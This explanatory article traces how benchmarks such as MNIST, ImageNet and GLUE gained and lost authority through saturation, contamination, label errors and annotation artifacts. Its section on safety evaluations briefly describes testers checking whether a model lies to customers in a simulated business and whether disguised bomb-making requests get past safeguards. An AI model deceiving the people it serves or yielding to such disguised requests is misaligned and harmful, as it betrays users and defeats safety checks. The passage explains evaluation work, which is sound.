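# What the rise and decline of machine learning leaderboards teaches about safety evaluation

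## What is a leaderboard, and why do researchers trust one?

A machine learning leaderboard is a public ranking of computer systems by their score on a shared test, called a benchmark. A benchmark has a fixed task, data, a scoring rule and a procedure that everyone follows. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Its researchers have measured progress mostly by benchmark scores since the late 1980s. The best-known benchmarks, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding English sentences, gained great authority but then lost much of their usefulness, because the best systems came so close to full marks that the scores no longer separated them. AI companies and governments now rely on similar tests to judge whether a system is safe to release,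 and those tests may lose their usefulness in the same way.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what a system must predict; a standard dataset, split into a training set and a test set; a metric, which turns the system's answers into a number; and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a system must identify handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in greyscale images. The most common version, as Hardt and Recht (2021) describe it in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. A team may use the training images however it likes, then runs the finished model on the test images and counts the correct answers. If the model gets 9,900 right, its accuracy is 99 per cent, and it ranks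 above every model with lower accuracy.

The split guards against memorising, since a program could store all 60,000 training images with their labels and still fail on new digits. Researchers want to know the expected error, the share of mistakes the model would make over endless new digits of the same kind. They use the benchmark to measure the empirical error, the share of mistakes on the test set. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

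Hardt and Recht show how the gap between a model's error on the test set and its error on new data from the same source depends on the number of test examples, n. For one model, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For k models on the same test set, the largest gap grows only as √(log k / n), so adding models widens it slowly. Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem behind these formulas, gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for one model on 10,000 images, at 95 per cent confidence, and about 2.3 points for a thousand models at once. The margin for a thousand models holds only if the builders settle on all of them before anyone looks at a score. In practice, builders look at the score, change the model and test again, and popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

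### An answer to mistrust

Shared tests began partly as a way to check other people's claims. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre, collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts how the two then tried another group's recognition method on them. Its inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy, but on the new characters it reached 19.6 per cent. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which was probably the first training/test split in the field. His error rate was still about 60 per cent. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay the postage, but Hardt and Recht think fewer than twenty may have gone out, and the practice faded.

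It came back because a funder had lost patience. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews, archives and publication counts, contrasts two ways a science can judge its work. Organic evaluation is the slow process familiar from universities. A few reviewers approve a paper for publication, and over the following years the rest of the field takes up the idea or ignores it, weighing novelty, cost, robustness and much else. Nobody is in charge, and the field doesn't rely on a single number. In formal evaluation, one body chooses one value or very few to judge work by and standardises the measurement, as in a clinical trial. This produces quick results that outsiders can understand, but the field gives up some of its freedom to decide what counts as good work.

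Early AI had only the organic kind, and it worked badly. The US defence research agency, DARPA, gave elite groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. The groups disagreed about what intelligence was, and their computers were too weak to test their theories on more than toy problems, such as small puzzles and simulated blocks. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson draw on, programme managers who lacked the technical background to judge the work watched the speakers for nervousness instead. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules entered by hand. The programs disappointed, and funding and academic posts became scarce in what the field calls an AI winter.

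According to Koch and Peterson, Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in 1985. (Orr and Kang credit Charles Wayne, the manager who ran the first contest in 1987.) Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to disclose its methods. Two teams entered. Carnegie Mellon's system followed hand-written rules, while the engineering firm BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that picks the most likely words given the sound. Theory-minded linguists had derided that method as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively, so a crude count of correct words settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

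The linguist Mark Liberman, who watched the programme grow, sets out its rules in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). The organisers published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan at the start. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral agency, wrote and released the scoring software. Teams received training data and a practice test, while the organisers held back the final test data for periodic public evaluations. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written of speech recognition research: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." The common task method, as this approach is called, answered that accusation because a neutral scorer and a hidden test left little room for deceit or glamour.

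Researchers complained that being tested twice a year was like being back in first grade. But the scoring software was public, and the same people were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without funding to get the shared data and attend the meetings.

### Why a rank carries weight

Leaderboards are popular partly because they save money. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, point out that a well-funded institution can pay once to collect and label the data, and everyone else can then take part. A newcomer can compete by getting a higher score, without first winning an argument about theory. Funders benefit too. Orr and Kang describe how scores let people who could not follow the methods judge the work, so DARPA no longer had to take an engineer's word that a project was on track.

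Ranking first then began to bring rewards. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the leading machine learning venues. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a recommendation system 10 per cent more accurate than its own. It posted the standings on a public leaderboard and drew more than 50,000 participants. The stakes have since become commercial. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's rank correlates with its adoption by customers. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a top score on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

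This kind of authority reinforces itself, because once a well-known paper has used a dataset, reviewers expect the next team to use it too, and research concentrates on a few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this concentration using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they use. For each of 133 research tasks, they computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It ranges from 0, when papers use the available datasets equally, to 1, when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank figures they quote.

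They estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language research, by an amount that depended on the statistical model they chose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed but used the new ones less, so a shortage of alternatives does not explain the concentration. Later studies found similar patterns. *AgentExpt* (2025), which covers 108,825 papers, finds that the reuse of established comparison methods has stayed above 70 per cent in recent years. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that a few datasets dominate that field, while many others are rarely used.

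Some concentration is healthy because, as Koch and colleagues say, a benchmark needs many users before anyone can tell whether it is good. In a later summary of the study, Koch (2023) stresses that the dangers of relying on few datasets are possible consequences that the study did not demonstrate.

### The price, and the defence

The main criticism of leaderboards is that they narrow research. If publication depends on a record score, the safest career move is to slightly improve the current best system. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. They counted methods in 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, and found that work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew rapidly after 2012 while work on rival approaches stagnated. Researchers also pay less attention to other qualities, such as how little data a method needs. They used to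 plot accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) call Wayne's programme a success, but they worry that the literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard" with little room for insight or explanation.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, add that an idea may have to survive years of poor scores before its value shows. Their best example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a tidier statistical method, looked stronger on benchmarks, and researchers shifted their attention to them.

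In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concedes nearly all of the critics' points but still defends benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real has to accept that benchmarks worked in some sense. ImageNet supported steady improvement for nearly a decade under fierce competition, and its ranking of models held up on other data even where the scores did not. Koch and Peterson worry about monoculture, but they also think that the field advanced fastest after it let outsiders set its tasks, and largely for that reason.

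There is good evidence that research narrowed to fewer methods, but weaker evidence that this did more harm than good, because publication counts cannot show what the neglected methods would have achieved with more attention. Graphics processors and very large datasets also contributed to the narrowing, since they happened to suit neural networks better than their rivals. Neural networks complicate the case both for and against leaderboards, because benchmark results helped push them aside around 2000 and a benchmark result brought them back in 2012.

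### How a score loses its meaning

A test can also have too little headroom, which is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the test allows. Researchers call a test saturated when it has little headroom left. On MNIST, the best methods now score about 99.87 per cent, which leaves 13 errors in 10,000 images. If the test images are a random draw, chance alone can move such a score by about seven images in either direction, so a small lead at the top is almost no evidence that one model is better than another. Lotfi and colleagues judge that the leading benchmarks were largely saturated by mid-2026.

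Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It breaks the condition that test data be independent of the model, so a contaminated score may reflect memory rather than skill. Orr and Kang mention that a dataset commonly used to train language models turned out to include test examples from GLUE. The risk has grown because developers now train on vast, barely sorted collections of web pages, and outsiders cannot find out what data a given model was trained on.

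Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the idea from psychology, which distinguishes a score on an intelligence test from intelligence itself. A result on MNIST supports a claim about more digits of the same kind, but the claim that a model can read handwriting needs further assumptions that somebody has to defend. The Netflix Prize shows how a measure can become less valid over time. A team won the $1 million prize in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering, and by then the company was streaming films and cared more about what people watched than about how many stars they would give.

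Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require test data to leak. Teams under pressure to raise a score will use whatever methods raise it, including ones that don't improve the underlying skill. Deliberate cheating is the extreme case, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats it as a kind of election fraud, with the datasets as voters, the models as candidates, and training on the test data as the manipulation.

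### Tests of safety

A safety evaluation is a test whose result people use to judge whether an AI system is safe to train, release or use. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm. Testers might give it questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. A high score is a sign of danger, and developers may cite a low one as evidence that the model lacks the ability, an argument known as a rule-out. A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave. Testers might have it run a simulated business in which lying to customers would increase profits, and count how often it lies. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model and the protections around it block harmful requests. For instance, testers might send thousands of requests for bomb-making instructions, some of them disguised,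 and record how many succeed.

Lotfi and colleagues doubt that the track record of ordinary benchmarks carries over to safety evaluations. The correct label for a handwritten 7 doesn't depend on who is grading, they reason, whereas people have to work out together what counts as safe or aligned. This objection is strongest for propensity evaluations, where testers must first agree on what counts as deception. It is weaker for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because whether a program can break into a given computer is a matter of fact.

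## How did ImageNet win its authority, and why did it lose it?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it from 2010 to 2017, and the 2012 result brought neural networks back into favour. The contest ended when the best entries made almost no errors. Researchers have since found that a good share of the labels are wrong, but papers on new image recognition systems still report scores on the same photographs.

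### Photographs for every noun

The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng and their colleagues wanted ImageNet to have pictures for most English nouns. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "coffee table" sits under "table". For each noun they queried several image search engines, using synonyms and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. People had to sort the results because search engines of the time were only about 10 per cent accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which Li and Deng co-wrote.

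The ImageNet team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a batch of candidate photographs with one noun and its definition, and clicked every photograph that contained the object. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category, and the team used their disagreements to decide how many votes the other photographs needed. Photographs of Burmese cats, for example, needed more votes than photographs of cats. The textbook chapter *Datasets* puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries.

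By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that when independent checkers went through a sample of 80 categories, 99.7 per cent of the images contained the object named in the label. But the workers had answered a yes-or-no question about one noun at a time, without choosing the best name for each photograph. A picture of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard could enter the collection under any of the three nouns, depending on which search had found it.

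### The contest

The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. They included 118 breeds of dog because researchers at the time wanted to test fine distinctions. Teams received about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images with public labels, which they could use for tuning. The test set held 150,000 new photographs in the first year and 100,000 after that. From 2011 on, the organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams uploaded their programs' answers to a server for scoring. PASCAL VOC, the older contest that ImageNet's was modelled on, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010.

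Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the image indicates which of the two the organisers chose as the label, so they let a program name up to five categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which any of the five guesses matches the label, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the program's most confident guess does. The contest reported error instead of accuracy. For N images, the top-5 error is (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Top-1 and top-5 error ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

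### The result of 2012

In the first two years, the winning programs described the edges, textures and colours in a picture in ways that engineers had designed, then used a fairly simple statistical method to sort the descriptions into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned its own descriptions from the pixels. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on graphics processors.

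On 100,000 images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 for a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent, and the next two teams had 27.0 and 27.1. The organisers calculated 99.9 per cent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 for the runner-up, so chance does not explain the gap. The older methods had also stopped improving. The best of them did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, though some categories had changed in between.

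Most machine learning researchers had regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026). AlexNet showed that a deep network was practical to run, and the contest didn't score elegance. Sceptics also had little reason to blame the test, because the organisers set the rules and supplied the data, the test labels were secret, and supporters of the older methods had competed on the same terms for two years. Rejecting the test in 2012 would have meant rejecting their own earlier results on it. Other teams then repeated the success. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests together, and the vast majority used deep networks.

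Contest entrants changed course faster than the wider field. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who were active in leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been more successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt. After 2012, scientists who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers but had less citation impact. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that researchers did not all change course at once, even after AlexNet led by ten points on a respected test.

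The winning error rate kept falling until the contest ended. The figures below come from Russakovsky and colleagues through 2014, and from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) for later years.

| Year | Winning top-5 error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 |
| 2011 | 25.8 |
| 2012 | 16.4 |
| 2013 | 11.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7 |
| 2015 | 3.6 |
| 2016 | 3.0 |
| 2017 | 2.3 |

The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012 but left the classification data alone after that, so the figures from 2012 onwards are directly comparable.

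### Where the "human-level" figure came from

Accounts of ImageNet often give human error as about 5 per cent, a number that comes from one of two annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the user to pick five. Untrained people did badly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who had practised.

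One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, had an error rate of 6.8 per cent on the same images. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0 per cent, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8 per cent on that sample. In nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes, the annotator had failed to notice that the right category was on the list. Labelling took about a minute per image, and several minutes for a difficult dog or monkey.

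In 2015 a network called ResNet won with an error of 3.57 per cent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that people sometimes describe this result as "super-human". Sampling error on 1,500 images is about 1.1 percentage points either way, so ResNet did beat the better annotator's score. But the two annotators differed by almost 7 points, so practice mattered far more than sampling error. The organisers also looked at 204 images that both annotators had labelled. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error drops to 2.4 per cent, against 4.9 for GoogLeNet.

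GoogLeNet and the better annotator also made very different kinds of mistakes, which an average error rate doesn't show. About 37 per cent of the annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar species or breeds, compared with 7 per cent of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, which gave the annotator almost no trouble. The comparison therefore supports the claim that by 2015 a program made fewer errors than one well-practised person at sorting web photographs into these 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph, but not the broader claim that computers see as well as people do.

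### Running out of room

In 2014 the organisers still thought the test was far from saturated. They took the best result any entry had achieved in each of the 1,000 categories and found perfect accuracy in 121, but only 59 per cent in the hardest. By 2017 there was little room for improvement, as the top four entries had error rates of 2.25, 2.48, 2.74 and 2.96 per cent.

First and second place were 0.23 points apart, or about 230 of the 100,000 test images. The gap was probably not luck, because chance moves error rates like these by only about 0.1 points on a test that large. But it was smaller than the likely number of labelling mistakes. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, which implies more than 300 in the full set. The order at the top could therefore depend on which program happened to agree with the wrong labels.

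The organisers retired the classification contest that year and held a workshop in July called *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), after the contest's initials. Researchers who kept using the data turned to top-1 accuracy, which had more room for improvement. They calculated it on the 50,000 validation images because the test labels remained secret. AlexNet scores about 56 per cent on that measure, and the best single model in a 2020 comparison scored 88.4. This left an apparent gap of more than 11 points, but nobody knew how many of the remaining errors came from the models and how many from the labels.

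### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and saw three faults in the original labelling procedure. Many photographs show several objects but carry one label. Workers who judged one noun in isolation accepted labels that looked wrong beside the alternatives, such as "quill" for a feather boa. A few categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

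Beyer and colleagues used models to propose labels and people to judge them. Five experts labelled 256 images as a reference, and the team chose six of 19 candidate models whose suggestions covered 97 per cent of the experts' labels. The team kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. The other 24,889 images went to paid raters, five for each task, who saw up to eight suggestions at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The team combined their answers using a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team set aside the 3,163 images left without a label. A model's first guess now counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

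The original ImageNet labels score 90.0 per cent by this standard. Two models from 2019 scored slightly more, about 90.5, so their predictions matched what people see in the photographs better than the labels used to grade them. Gains on the old labels had also become less meaningful. One extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of that drop occurs because the new standard is more lenient and leaves fewer errors to remove. Even a model that went from the middle of the list to a perfect score on both sets of labels would gain only about 0.7 points on the new labels for each point on the old.

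There is more direct evidence that models had learned the labellers' habits. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that recognised every object and picked one of the correct names at random would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71 per cent of the time. Learning which correct name the labellers tended to choose had raised the models' scores without making them better at recognising objects.

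Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the labels in ten popular datasets, including ImageNet. Their method, confident learning, uses a trained model's probabilities to flag examples whose labels look unlikely. It flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged image, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. This confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6 per cent of the validation set. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten datasets and was 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

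The method could confirm only errors it had flagged, so experts reviewed a sample that included unflagged images, spending about a minute on each. They found problems with 16 per cent of the unflagged images, which brings the estimate for the whole set close to 20 per cent. In more than half of those cases, two labels were equally right. Excluding them, the experts' figures imply that roughly 9 per cent of the labels are plainly wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which describes an ongoing effort to relabel the validation set with trained annotators, reports about 12 per cent and finds that a third of the images need more than one label. The organisers' estimate of 0.3 per cent was probably so much lower because checkers who ask whether a label is acceptable will pass many labels that they would reject if they compared them with the alternatives.

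When Northcutt and colleagues removed the images with these errors, the ranking of 34 models remained largely unchanged. But the order mostly reversed on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, the best model on the original labels, fell to 29th place, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. Some of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images, though. A model related to ResNet-18 had flagged them and supplied the alternative labels, which gives similar models an advantage.

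Some of the remaining errors came from the models, not the labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study of the mistakes that strong models still made on images with several labels. Nearly half turned out to be valid alternative answers, but human reviewers could easily recognise about 40 per cent as real errors. Beyer and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Yes, and no", because the original labels were near the end of their usefulness but the photographs could serve for years with better ones.

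### The categories for people

Critics also objected to what the collection contained. WordNet, which dates from the last century, includes racial and sexual slurs among its nouns for people. ImageNet's makers had removed the entries that WordNet marked as offensive, but others remained. Users also reported that systems trained on image collections of this kind gave offensive answers or worked less well for some groups.

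Yang and colleagues responded on behalf of ImageNet's makers. Twelve graduate students reviewed the 2,832 categories for people and marked as unsafe any that were offensive in themselves or could offend when applied to someone in a photograph, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 categories, with about 600,000 images, and the team announced a plan to remove them all. Of the remaining 1,239, the team judged only 158 to be visible in a picture, since a photograph can't show, for example, that someone is a philanthropist. For those 158, the team planned a tool that would let users balance the images by gender, skin colour and age.

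This dispute had little to do with the ranking, because the contest used only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. It damaged ImageNet's standing as training data. Yang and colleagues also cite a finding that most of the photographs come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them do worse on pictures from elsewhere. A top score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can recognise objects in general than the contest's fame suggested.

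### After the contest

In the years after the last contest, the centre of AI research also moved to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and the most closely watched rankings were about language. Researchers changed how they trained image models too. The contest had compared methods fairly because everyone trained on the same pictures, the only ones the rules allowed until 2013. In 2014 the organisers opened a separate track for outside data and expected to revise the rules again. Both models that outscored the original labels had trained on outside images, so their lead could have come from better methods or from more data.

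ImageNet's original labels particularly disadvantage newer kinds of model. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised the scores of models trained on labelled images by up to 1.2 points, and the scores of language models that can also read images by 5 to 6 points. The likely reason is that models trained on ImageNet had already learned its quirks.

Even so, researchers have kept using the dataset long after the contest ended. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most widely reported number in image recognition. Most researchers calculate it with the labels from 2012. It is now useful mainly for comparing new models with a long record of earlier ones.

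Researchers also use ImageNet for pre-training, in which a network first learns from ImageNet and then adapts to another task, often one with far fewer examples. They have built systems this way that locate objects, caption pictures and estimate depth from a single photograph. ImageNet can be useful for pre-training even when benchmark scores have no room left to improve, and probably even when a fair number of its labels are wrong. When Beyer and colleagues dropped the roughly 10 per cent of training images whose labels didn't match a strong model's predictions, a standard network's top-1 accuracy rose only from 76.0 to 76.4 per cent.

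Other researchers have built new tests based on ImageNet. Some add blur or noise to its photographs, and others collect sketches, cartoons or unusual views of the same objects, to see whether a model still recognises them. Models have more room to improve on these tests than on the original, but Volkov and colleagues found that the tests share its faults. Those that reuse the photographs keep the wrong labels, and even a test set rebuilt from new photographs has the same overlapping categories.

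## Why was GLUE replaced after one year and SuperGLUE overtaken within two?

GLUE, a benchmark of how well programs understand English, lasted about one year, compared with eight for ImageNet's contest. Researchers released GLUE in 2018, and by July 2019 the top program scored higher than the people they had paid to take the same test. They replaced it with a harder benchmark called SuperGLUE, and programs passed the human score on that at the end of 2020. Programs with high scores still misread sentences that people find easy, so the scores overstated how much English the programs understood.

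### Nine tasks, one number

In 2018 most language programs did a single task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets to reward programs whose knowledge of English carries over from one task to another. Some datasets had hundreds of thousands of training examples and one had only 634, so a program that learned every task from scratch would do badly on those with few examples. Four of the tasks test inference, in which the program reads one text, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it.

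As in ImageNet's contest, a server scores the answers that teams upload. For four of the datasets, nobody had published the test labels. The leaderboard ranks systems by the plain average of the nine task scores, so a task with 146 test questions counts as much as one with 391,000. The average also mixes metrics. Most tasks use accuracy, but the grammar task uses Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers (100 on GLUE's scale).

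### From 70 to 88 in about a year

The best score was 70.0 when GLUE came out. It rose because models were pre-trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, rather than on photographs as with ImageNet. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 this way, and Google's BERT reached about 80. By 24 May 2019 a BERT variant called BigBird had 83.9, and in early July XLNet had 88.4.

The headroom left on GLUE depended on how well people could do. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired workers online and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. They excluded anyone who got fewer than 65 per cent of these right. They drew at most 500 test questions per task, collected five workers' answers to each, and scored the majority answer as they would a model's. The average score was 87.1.

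The table shows their results for people and for BigBird. Where a task has two measures, the figure is the average of the two.

| Task | Test examples | People | BigBird, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 1,000 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 1,800 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 1,700 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 1,400 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
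| Are two questions on the website Quora the same? (QQP) | 391,000 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| Inference, many kinds of text (MultiNLI) | 20,000 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 5,400 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| Inference, news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 3,000 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 146 | 95.9 | 65.1 |

Nangia and Bowman had good reason to call their estimate conservative, meaning that people could probably do better. The workers had 20 examples of each task, while BigBird had 364,000 for the Quora questions. Linguistics students had earlier scored 71.3 on the grammar task, about five points more than the workers. With at most 1,000 training examples per task, BERT's average fell from 80.5 to 70.7, and it did worse than people on both tasks of judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing.

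A score on the Quora task may also reflect how well a model has learned the labelling conventions. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that would reproduce the official labels. Even when all five workers agreed, their answer matched the label only 89.4 per cent of the time, while BERT matched it 92.5 per cent of the time on the same questions. Either many labels are wrong or they follow a convention that nobody had explained to the workers but that a program can learn from 364,000 examples. ImageNet models had similarly learned which of several correct names the labellers preferred.

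For most of GLUE's life, no system did better on the pronoun puzzles than one that always gave the most common answer, which scores 65.1 per cent. Then researchers found a rule of thumb for generating extra training examples, and accuracy rose to 90.4 per cent. That gain, on a task with 146 test questions, raised the nine-task average by 2.8 points, about twice XLNet's 1.3-point lead over people in July.

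### What the average left out

GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which did not count towards the ranking. Wang and colleagues wrote them to show which kinds of sentence cause trouble. In one, the program must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird" follows from "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". It doesn't, though the reverse does. Six language researchers labelled a sample and scored 0.80 on a version of Matthews correlation for three possible answers. In mid-2019, when the best average GLUE score was already above the human estimate, programs had reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic set. On some kinds of sentence, such as those that depend on the word "or", they scored at or below chance.

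Online workers later scored 0.77 on a version with two possible answers, so the researchers' expertise does not explain the gap. But Wang and colleagues chose the examples to cover difficult features of English, so 0.42 does not estimate how programs would do on everyday text.

The averages were high partly because of how people had produced the data. An annotation artifact is an accidental clue to the right answer, left by the people who wrote or labelled the examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found such clues in MultiNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, and in SNLI, an older dataset. For both, workers had read a premise and written three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false one is to add a negation. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one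 worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

In SNLI, "sleeping" is a clue to a false hypothesis, since it contradicts almost any activity. True hypotheses tend to be short and vague. The instructions to annotators may have encouraged this, because their example of a true hypothesis for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest clues to a true hypothesis.

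Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0 per cent right on SNLI and about 53 per cent on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer gets about 35. They called a test question easy if this classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The best of three strong models scored 77.0 per cent on MultiNLI's main test set, with 87.6 on the easy questions and 64.1 on the hard ones. The 77.0 overstates the model's ability, but the 64.1 probably understates it, because many of the hard questions contain clues that point to the wrong answer.

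Deleting the easy questions would not solve the problem. If someone removes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve it either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in examples that language models wrote.

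In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts that also use the premise. The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs that cover this shortcut and two narrower ones. The shortcut works in half the pairs and fails in the other half.

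A version of BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time when a shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, it was right only 16, 4 and 16 per cent of the time for the three shortcuts tested, while random guessing would get 50. Online workers averaged 76 per cent on HANS and linguists 97, and the workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked.

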